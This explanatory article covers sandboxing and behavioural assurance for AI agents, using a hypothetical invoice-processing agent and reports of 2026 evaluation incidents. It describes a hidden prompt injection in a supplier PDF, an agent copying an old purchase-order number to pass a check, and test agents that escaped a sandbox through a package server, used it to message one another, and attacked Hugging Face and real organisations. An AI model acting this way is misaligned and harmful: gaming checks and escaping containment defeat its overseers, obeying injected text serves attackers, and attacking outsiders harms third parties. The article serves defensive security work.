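# Sandboxing and behavioural assurance for AI agents

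## What an AI agent is and what a sandbox does

Sandboxing and behavioural assurance are two ways of making an AI agent safe enough to use. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Behavioural assurance is confidence, based mainly on tests and observation, that the agent will act acceptably with whatever it can still reach. Sandboxing comes from computer security and is older than language models, while behavioural assurance developed mainly from the testing of AI models.

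A hypothetical example makes both easier to follow. A company of about two hundred people uses an agent in its accounts department. Suppliers send their invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent reads them, looks up each supplier in a database of contract prices and bank details, writes to the supplier when something does not match, and proposes payments. It cannot release money. A clerk reviews the day's proposals every afternoon and approves or rejects them. The agent can also run short scripts, because invoices arrive as PDFs, scans and spreadsheets and it has to add up their lines.

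The company is invented, but a similar agent appears in a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation has an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The agencies distinguish such systems from ordinary generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. An agent connects to other software and acts through it without a person stepping in each time, often towards a goal that nobody has fully specified. "Pay the invoices that are in order" is such a goal, because nobody at the company has written down what "in order" means for a half-delivered pallet.

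### One pass through the loop

A language model only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and the accounts agent can follow the same ones.

Say a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €4,180. The harness combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the text of the email and its attachment into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, in this case to look up the supplier in the database. The harness runs the query, adds the result (the bank account on file and an order for 440 units at €9.50) to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

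The next output is a request to run a script that adds up the invoice lines. The harness runs it and appends the total, which matches the order, to the prompt. The third output is a request to the payment system for a proposal with the supplier's name, account, amount and due date. The payment system confirms that the proposal is in the queue, and the harness appends the confirmation to the prompt. The fourth output is a sentence reporting that the invoice matched and that a payment is awaiting approval. It contains no tool call, so the turn ends and the harness waits for the next email.

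The proposal is already in the queue by the time the closing sentence appears. Bolin makes the same point about coding agents, whose main output is often the code they change on somebody's machine rather than the final message. One turn can also include hundreds of tool calls. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle as perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. They add that a bare loop can run indefinitely, so harnesses in commercial use cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time.

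The model never accesses the database or the payment system directly. It outputs a request, and other software carries it out. This separation is the most important detail for safety because a program can inspect the request and refuse it before it is carried out.

### What the sandbox encloses

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, network, credentials and system functions that a program inside it can use. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition from a March 2000 bulletin. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page loaded into the visitor's browser. The visitor had no reason to trust the applet, so the browser ran it with very few permissions.

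A script that a model wrote a second ago deserves similar caution. It may contain a mistake, or something that a supplier's attachment put there. Code that an agent generates can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment has, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* documentation warns developers. The accounts department therefore runs the scripts in an environment that holds today's invoices and nothing else: no payroll folder, no database password, no connection to the internet. A script that tries to open the payroll folder finds that there isn't one. (Isolation technologies differ in how firmly they hold this line, and so do the reference monitors, the components that check each access against the rules.)

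A sandbox may contain only some parts of an agent. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software, have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, the accounts agent's scripts run in the sandbox, while its mail, database and payment tools are ordinary services outside it, each with its own permissions. So "the agent runs in a sandbox" may be true only of the scripts, and the company can't infer from it what the agent can do by email. Containment is the broader term for limiting what an agent can affect through controls outside the agent, whatever it tries to do. It includes the sandbox, the database permissions and any limit on payments.

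Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced sandboxing for the coding agent Claude Code, calls for two kinds of isolation. Filesystem isolation confines the agent to certain directories, and network isolation confines it to approved servers. Anthropic argues that neither is much use alone, because an agent under an attacker's influence could send out sensitive files over an unrestricted network, or use an unrestricted filesystem to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

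Egress control is the part of network isolation that limits the outside destinations to which a sandboxed program can send data. The scripts in the accounts department need no outside destinations. The harness does, so the company confines it as well but lets it reach the mail server, the supplier database, the payment system and the service that hosts the model. Those four make up an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused. Under NIST's entry for *whitelist*, the older name, such a list can hold email addresses, network ports or applications as well as host computers. Any request from the harness to a fifth address fails. This prevents it from sending data to a thief's address, but also from using a currency converter for an invoice in Swiss francs.

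Commercial products work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access* documentation, setup scripts for Codex's cloud tasks run with full internet access, but by default Codex turns the connection off before the agent takes over. Users can turn it back on, and OpenAI advises them to allow only the domains and methods the task needs. A method is a type of web request, so a user might let an agent fetch pages from a site without letting it post anything there.

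An allowlist entry for a service lets an agent use every function reachable through that service. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of its own agent products, says the company's engineers used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now think of it as a "capability grant". The accounts agent's allowlist includes the mail server because the agent has to write to suppliers. Unless another rule restricts recipients and attachments, the same entry lets the agent write to anyone and attach anything.

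The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much harm one could do, and the blast radius is the second part. Sometimes it can be calculated. If the payment system rejects any proposal above €5,000 and accepts at most 20 a day from the agent, the clerk can receive at most €100,000 of bad proposals a day, whatever the model outputs. The database has no such limit, but the type of access makes a large difference. If the agent can only read the supplier records, it can leak bank details. If it can also write to them, one wrong account number misdirects every later payment to that supplier, including those that people enter by hand. Email has no obvious figure, because the harm depends on what is sent, such as what is in a price list that goes to a competitor.

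In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments. Assessing the risk of the minor tool on its own would not have revealed this, because the damage depends on what the agent can access.

### When data becomes instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the packaging supplier's PDF has a line at the bottom in white text on a white background. It says the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and includes a request for a list of all open invoices by reply email. The clerk would see a blank margin, but the software extracts the line with the rest of the PDF's text, and the harness puts it in the prompt.

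The trick is possible because the model receives everything as one sequence of text, including both the company's instructions and the supplier's attachment. Codex gives each message a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with the system's instructions ranking above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. The model still has to respect this ranking, and an injection succeeds when it doesn't. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this failure as a loss of isolation, in which content that should have stayed data starts to steer the agent.

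Researchers usually call the white-on-white line an indirect injection, because it arrives in material the agent reads while working. The term "direct injection" is less settled. Jing and colleagues use it to mean a user's own input overriding the system builder's instructions. Anthropic's engineers also use it when an outsider writes a harmful prompt and persuades an employee to paste it in. In the accounts department, this would be a friendly email asking the clerk to run a ready-made prompt through the agent.

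### Three places where trouble starts

An agent can do harm even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's engineers sort the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse covers both malice and carelessness. For example, a clerk with a €5,000 limit might tell the agent to enter a €9,000 invoice as two proposals of €4,500. The clerk may be stealing, but more likely the person who can authorise larger sums has gone home.

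Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. Suppose the payment system rejects a proposal because the invoice has no purchase order number. The agent copies a number from an older order by the same supplier, and the proposal goes through. The harm comes from the agent's pursuit of its task. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. This is called specification gaming, which means that the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. According to Anthropic, a more capable model makes fewer obvious errors but is also better at finding a way round a restriction, so greater capability does not simply reduce misbehaviour.

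External attackers reach the agent through tools, files or the network. Examples include the doctored PDF and a conventional break-in to the machine that runs the harness.

The three can look identical in the payment system, because a proposal to pay the wrong account contains the same few fields of data whether it results from a dishonest clerk, a misreading of a blurred scan or a line of white text. Some controls work regardless of the cause. Anthropic's engineers point out that nothing inside the sandbox can leak a password that never enters it. Training the model to ignore instructions in attachments, however, is aimed at the attacker and has no obvious effect on the clerk who splits invoices.

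### Reach and conduct

Two questions about the accounts agent therefore need separate answers. What can it reach? And what will it do with what it can reach?

The company can largely answer the first question by checking its own settings: the folders in the sandbox, the four allowlist entries, the database permissions and the ceiling on payments. (The settings don't show whether the software really enforces them.) The company can't answer the second from settings, because the answer depends on the model, its instructions and what suppliers happen to send next. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes a similar distinction in presenting a program that judges an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Sandboxes constrain where actions execute, and a judgement on the action itself can be added to any of them. The same distinction separates a contained agent from a trustworthy one.

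Behavioural assurance addresses the second question. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use the term mainly for behavioural evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Both rely on evidence of what an observer can see the model do. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes the aim as showing that agents behave as intended, consistently and measurably, across the situations in which users meet them. It studies agents with assigned personas, but two of the properties it measures, consistency and drift, also apply to agents in an office. A consistent agent would, for example, check a large supplier who pleads urgency as strictly as a small one who doesn't. Drift is a systematic departure from the intended behaviour.

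The company might replay 500 old invoices through the agent in a test environment, after altering 25 of them to include a new bank account, a duplicate invoice number or a hidden instruction. Staff would then review the log of tool calls. The log would record what the agent did in the test, but would not by itself establish that the agent never proposes payment to an account that isn't on file. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats a behavioural observation as candidate evidence, which does not automatically establish or overturn any claim. The observation must first be valid and apply to the case at hand. If the company tested last year's model, or ran the test with the email tool switched off, the log may be of little use in judging the agent now at work. Even if evidence does count against an agent, the operator need not switch it off.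 The operator could require human approval for certain actions, or cut the ceiling on a proposal from €5,000 to €500.

The remaining term, content-level safety, concerns whether what an agent writes, sends or changes is correct and harmless, as opposed to where it goes. It is broader than "content safety" in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), which covers harm that lies in the output itself. That paper contrasts content safety with action safety, where the harm lies in a mismatch between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. For example, a command to delete a record may contain no offensive words but still be harmful because nobody authorised the deletion. Content-level safety also includes ordinary accuracy. Suppose an accounts department's agent writes to the packaging supplier, at the right address and through the permitted mail server, and confirms a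 debt of €1,480 when the company owes €4,180. The egress control lets the message through because the destination is on its list. To catch the error, a person or program has to check the message against what the company owes.

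## What a sandbox guarantees, and on what conditions

A sandbox guarantees only that any program running inside it stays within the policy. The policy is the set of accesses that the operator allows, such as reading today's invoices or writing to a scratch folder. Let P be that set, and for any program p, let E(p) be everything that p reads, changes or sends outside its own working memory. The sandbox guarantees that E(p) ⊆ P for every p.

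The claim covers every script the model in the accounts department might have written, so the company doesn't need to know which one it has. The script might be a tidy one that adds up invoice lines, a badly written one that would delete the parent folder, or one that follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF.

The claim holds only under four conditions:

1. The trusted computing base is correct. This is the hardware and software that must work properly for the guarantee to hold.
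2. The configuration matches the policy that the operator intended.
3. Every effect passes through the boundary.
4. No permitted service passes on wider reach of its own.

The conditions follow from ideas that computer security researchers developed in the 1970s for shared mainframes, so none of this is specific to agents.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine, but existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) started from the harder case of a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write and run any program. An agent that generates its own code, and may be following a stranger's instructions, is in much the same position.

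Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell holds the privileges, such as "read" or "execute". In the accounts department, the invoice script's row has "read" in the column for today's invoices and nothing in the payroll column.

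The mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter it can grant itself any access. It must run on every access, because any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements.

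Anderson's example of a failure is the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register limited each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with that limit suspended. Anderson observed that the supervisor was in effect an extension of the user while it worked on behalf of that user's program. The machine's security therefore depended on 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken in repeatedly.

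Tracing a single request through such a monitor shows why there are four conditions. Suppose a script requests a file. First, every effect has to pass through the boundary, because the monitor's decision is irrelevant if the script can get the file without a request. Second, the trusted computing base has to be correct, which means that the monitor applies its list correctly and nothing in the sandbox can change the monitor. Third, the list has to match what the company meant, because the monitor will enforce a wrong entry as reliably as a right one. Fourth, the script must get no access beyond what the list grants. If the script may call a service that has more authority than the script and uses it on request, the service is an extension of the script, just as the GCOS supervisor was an extension of the user. The service's authority then belongs in P, whether or not anyone wrote it there.

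In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers easily forget it. For example, Claude Code could once run some code from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

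Another of the eight, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. The guarantee doesn't depend on this, since a sandbox whose policy permits everything still satisfies E(p) ⊆ P for every program, but such a sandbox is worthless. Least privilege makes the guarantee useful by keeping P small.

Their principle of fail-safe defaults is the reason to prefer an allowlist to a denylist, a list of forbidden things. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a denylist lets something through and may never show up in normal use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, gives recent evidence for this. One of the papers tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending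 on the kind of bypass. An allowlist still has to be correct, and Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and that none deals with errors in writing the policy.

### What each layer adds, and what it depends on

Current systems spread the monitor's job over several layers, and each one changes the list of things that have to be correct.

A program can do arithmetic and use its own memory directly. For anything else, such as opening a file, sending data or starting another program, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine. The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program on the ordinary kernel but restricts which system calls it can make and which files it can access.

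On Linux, a feature named seccomp filters system calls. A filter can examine a call's arguments, but it can't follow a pointer, which is an argument that gives only the memory address of the data. This limit prevents a program from swapping the data after the filter checks it and before the kernel uses it. It also means that the filter can't read the name of the file a program wants to open, so some other mechanism has to decide which files are allowed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes the filter as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

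A process sandbox depends on the whole host kernel, because the kernel that enforces the rules is also the one the program can attack through any permitted call. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, describe such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. They have a competing design to promote, but their point about the structure is sound. They add that a filter is only meaningful if someone tailors it to the program. That is hard to do for an agent because nobody knows in advance what scripts the model will write, so the filter has to be broad.

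gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary application and reimplements the Linux system calls in Go, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. If a script asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and no call reaches the host. Some requests do lead the Sentry to make a host call, but it makes that call itself, from a short permitted set, and never forwards the script's. A separate process handles requests for files that the Sentry can't serve. Even the all-powerful "root" account inside the sandbox has no such power outside it, as Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, point out in a demonstration with three agents.

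To break out through system calls, an attacker has to exploit the Sentry and then the host kernel, which share no code. The tradeoff is that programs can't use kernel features the Sentry lacks, and some workloads run more slowly. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, gVisor relies on the host to stop a program from using up all the memory, and on the host and hardware to prevent side channels, in which a program infers secrets from traces such as processor timing. The protection also depends on the software that starts the container, because an attacker who gets it to start one without gVisor bypasses the Sentry.

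A virtual machine goes further and gives the program a complete kernel of its own on simulated hardware. The processor enforces the separation, and a program called the hypervisor handles the guest's interactions with the host. This requires setting memory aside in advance and booting a second kernel. Amazon faced this overhead in Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Containers start faster, but they give code direct access to some kernel functions. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) presents Firecracker, released in November 2018, as a way to get the security of virtual machines at close to the speed of containers.

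Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with nearly all the simulated hardware removed, including the BIOS and PCI bus. *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that Firecracker has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU, a widely used emulator. This applies Anderson's demand for smallness to a commercial product, although having less code only makes verification easier and doesn't replace it.

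According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the security of a virtual machine depends on how much code the host exposes to emulate devices and support the guest, as well as on the virtualisation hardware. This makes the three technologies hard to rank, although gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, so a company that chooses between them relies mostly on design arguments and track records.

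All of these confine code on a machine, while an egress proxy confines that code's network traffic. The proxy sits outside the sandbox as the only route out and checks each destination against the allowlist. The operator has to trust that the proxy reads addresses correctly and that there is no other route. Even looking up a website's name can carry data out, because a program can put the data in the name. Data can also leave through an approved destination, so it matters which services are on the list.

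Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials remain in the host's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token that has narrower rights and lasts for the session, and the operator can revoke it without affecting the user's own access. Keeping a password outside the sandbox prevents its theft, but the agent may still be able to use it. If a component outside the sandbox attaches the password to any request the agent makes, the agent can do everything the password allows without seeing it.

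The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities with a harness called Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation on three axes, each with its own level of strength: the tools the model may use, the protection of the host, and access to the network. A test might need both the open internet and a strong virtual machine. But the commands' results have to return to Inspect, and AISI expects that agents may one day use them to attack Inspect's code.

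*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) treats the harness as the agent's kernel and the tools as its system calls. By that analogy, the harness should keep its checks separate from the code that handles hostile input. In the four agents the paper studied, file access control ran at the same privilege level as input processing, so it was not tamper-proof.

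### Three designs and what they cost

Anthropic has used three of these arrangements in its own products, for users with very different needs.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Sandboxed process on the developer's machine | Virtual machine on the user's desktop |
| Blast radius | The session's container | The local workspace | The folders the user mounts |
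| Overhead | Starting a container | Very little delay | Booting a full virtual machine |
| Demand on the user | None | Must understand shell commands | None |

The server-side container has the smallest blast radius but also offers the least functionality. Its filesystem lasts for one session, and the agent can't access the user's own files. The main risk is to Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers, a long-standing problem for anyone who runs untrusted code.

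A coding agent needs the developer's files, so that arrangement doesn't work for Claude Code. At launch, Claude Code could read freely and asked permission for everything else. Users tired of the prompts within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox built with the operating system's own tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files, can write inside the workspace, and has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

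That figure is Anthropic's own and counts interruptions, not attacks prevented. It does show a practical benefit of the guarantee, which is that nobody has to judge a command in advance once the boundary rules out its worst effects. The table's "local workspace" slightly understates the agent's access. The agent can only damage the workspace, but it can read files outside it, and only the network rule keeps what it reads on the machine.

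By design, a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. This is another weak point, because a tired user or a persuasive injection can get a command exempted. A developer may be able to judge such an exception, but most office workers can't read shell commands, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that allowed no exceptions. Cowork's first version put the entire agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel. Only a settings folder and the folders the user had chosen were visible from inside, and users could mount a folder as read-only or allow writing but not deletion.

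This design's isolation also hid the agent from companies' security monitoring, and any failure at start-up left the user with a frozen product. Anthropic later moved the agent loop and the locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, but kept code execution inside. It now treats the tool servers like any other software that a user installs. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the loop minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is reasonable for the code, but the guarantee no longer covers the tool servers, which are now outside the boundary.

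### Why the guarantee differs in kind from a statement about the model

The company's test on 500 old invoices can only show how the agent tends to behave, and a new version of the model or an untried attack could change that. The sandbox's guarantee covers every program, including those that no tester imagined, and it is the same whether the agent is honest, confused or hijacked through a supplier's PDF. Anthropic similarly says that training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment limits what it can do. Rashidi adds that even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents the action.

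One could object that the four conditions are uncertain too. Nobody has proved that the Linux kernel is free of errors. Anderson was scathing about "tiger teams", which tested computers by trying to break into them, because a team's failure leaves the security of the system unknown. Confidence in a sandbox therefore also rests on incomplete evidence, and perhaps it differs from confidence in a model only in degree.

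The objection is right about the evidence, but a sandbox is a different kind of object from a model. It is a fixed piece of software with a stated rule to check it against. People can read its code, and when someone finds a flaw, a patch removes it for everybody. Attackers have also spent years trying to break the common components. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable, and the failures came from the newer parts its own engineers had built around them. No comparable rule defines what it means for an agent to process invoices sensibly, and no patch reliably removes one bad tendency from a model without affecting the rest of its behaviour.

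The agent's abilities still affect whether the conditions for the guarantee hold, even though the guarantee does not depend on its intentions. A more capable agent is better at finding a flaw in the trusted computing base, so a sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may need to be stronger for this year's, even if this year's model is better behaved.

### The accounts agent, layer by layer

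The company's scripts run in a sandbox that holds all of today's invoices. Under least privilege, each invoice would instead get a fresh gVisor container with read-only access to that one file, no network, and limits on memory and running time. gVisor's developers recommend separate sandboxes for different customers' workloads, and the same reasoning applies to suppliers. With separate containers, a script influenced by the packaging supplier's PDF can't read a competitor's prices. This isolation depends on the Sentry, the host kernel, the container software and the processor. If the server also runs the payroll, a microVM or a separate machine would be a sensible expense.

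The script's output is a permitted effect, so the container won't stop the script from printing "this supplier has changed banks" next to the total. That text then goes back to the harness and into the prompt.

The harness can't run in that container because it needs access to the four services on its allowlist. It runs in its own container, with a proxy that enforces the list. The payment password stays in a small gateway that accepts only proposals, and the harness holds a token that expires every evening. The database itself enforces read-only access. A faulty or hijacked harness could still misuse its existing access but couldn't expand it.

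Any of the four conditions could still fail in ordinary use. An administrator might mount the whole accounts folder instead of just the invoice file, and the sandbox, working as configured, would give scripts access to the payroll. A colleague might connect a spreadsheet tool that runs directly on the server, outside every container. The mail server might deliver to a helpdesk address that automatically resets passwords for any internal sender. The agent could then reset a password by sending an email, even though its allowlist has no entry for password resets. A flaw in gVisor or the host kernel might let a script escape its container.

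The ceiling of €100,000 a day in bad proposals depends on the same conditions. The payment system itself must enforce both limits behind the ceiling, and the agent must have no second account there. If a developer puts the limit of 20 proposals in the harness because that is quicker to build, anyone who gains control of the harness can raise it. The harness is exposed to this risk because it is the program that reads the suppliers' emails.

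## How sandboxes fail

During security tests in 2026, AI agents from several leading developers attacked the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The incidents had different causes. At OpenAI, agents got past the sandbox boundary through a service they were allowed to use. In tests that the contractor Irregular ran for four developers, there was no boundary because the machines had an unintended live internet connection. The UK's AISI had opened its boundary on purpose, so none of the four conditions for the guarantee failed.

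All of these tests measured hacking skill, and the testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see its full extent. Outsiders therefore relied on the sandbox for protection much more than usual.

### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each run had its own container without direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so the containers could reach Artifactory, a server that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, this arrangement was meant to reduce the containers' contact with the internet.

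The agents got packages from Artifactory, but the shared login OpenAI had issued them also let them write files to the server. In May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until agents in different runs were using the server as a message board. They didn't need a flaw in the software to do this. The fourth condition failed because a permitted service gave the agents access that the policy didn't mention.

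The agents did have to exploit a flaw to get internet access. Artifactory could contact outside servers, and the agents found vulnerabilities that let them send their own requests through it. OpenAI relied on Artifactory to refuse such requests, which made it part of the trusted computing base, so the first condition failed here as well.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
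- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable. It resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw.

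The following day, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent later did the same. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, so the agent connected through Artifactory, a permitted service.

The agents next attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production workers, the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or nearly three a minute. The only customer content the agents accessed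 was five datasets whose names suggest a link to the benchmark's challenges. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

A boundary at Hugging Face failed too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's workers, and the intruder spread from there. When the company published this on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose it was. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs only after an alert on 19 July about activity in its own network, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then its agents had been escaping their sandbox for 12 days.

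The two companies reconstructed the attack from different logs, and their accounts broadly agree. The missed warnings are less well corroborated. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June is OpenAI's own, but it is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

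### Tests with no boundary

Irregular, a security-testing company, builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment had a live connection.

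The second condition failed here because the configuration didn't match Anthropic's intended policy. Claude got out without needing an unknown flaw. The sentence in the prompt had no effect on the network, and it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real website and broke in.

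Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders when it has an open connection, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had one. It is more telling that neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July, although the earliest of the three incidents dates from April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

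Three other developers had similar cases:

- Google's Gemini accessed three organisations during a test in May. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, a comparison of the incidents, treats the details as provisional, because they come from statements to journalists and Google has published no technical report.
- Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, as Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports.
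- OpenAI said that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

These victims can't simply be added up, because some of the accounts may describe the same one. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accounts all mention a fictional target that shared its name with something real, but the companies don't identify it.

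Irregular and its clients agree that the internet access was unintended, but they differ over how to describe the failure and who was responsible. Irregular insisted that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It is right that this was not an escape, since the sandbox had no working boundary, but that does not excuse Irregular, whose job was to provide one. Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible.

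Outsiders can't yet settle the matter. A critic quoted by The Record objected that Irregular's statement gave no dates, named nobody as responsible for the corrections, and offered no way to verify them. Irregular said at the time that it had no active issues, while its audit was still under way. Anthropic has since engaged METR to investigate its incidents independently.

### Internet access on purpose

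AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Its technical paper covers 122 attempts at two challenges and reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The attempts were unsuccessful, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

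No model escaped its sandbox, and EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) treats that separately from the agents' conduct. Host protection held in this test, but network access was wide open, so the guarantee protected only AISI's machines. In the notation of the guarantee, P included the public internet, so E(p) ⊆ P remained true while agents tried to attack third parties.

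The agents also lacked explicit instructions about what they must not do online. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed this among five possible contributing factors.

Irregular makes a serious argument for giving sandboxed models internet access, in a post-mortem described in CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may understate what they could do with a model, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But internet access also creates risks for third parties who never agreed to take part in the test. A tester could reduce those risks with an allowlist of the sites a challenge needs, though this would make the test less realistic.

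The three kinds of failure need different remedies. A check from inside the sandbox before each run would have revealed Irregular's open connection. The same check would have passed at OpenAI, where direct access was blocked as intended, and at AISI, where the network was working as planned.

### Configuration or capability

One interpretation is that well-configured sandboxes would have prevented these incidents. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security analysis, also recommends traditional measures based on the attack on Hugging Face: isolating whatever executes code, and using credentials that grant narrow access and expire quickly.

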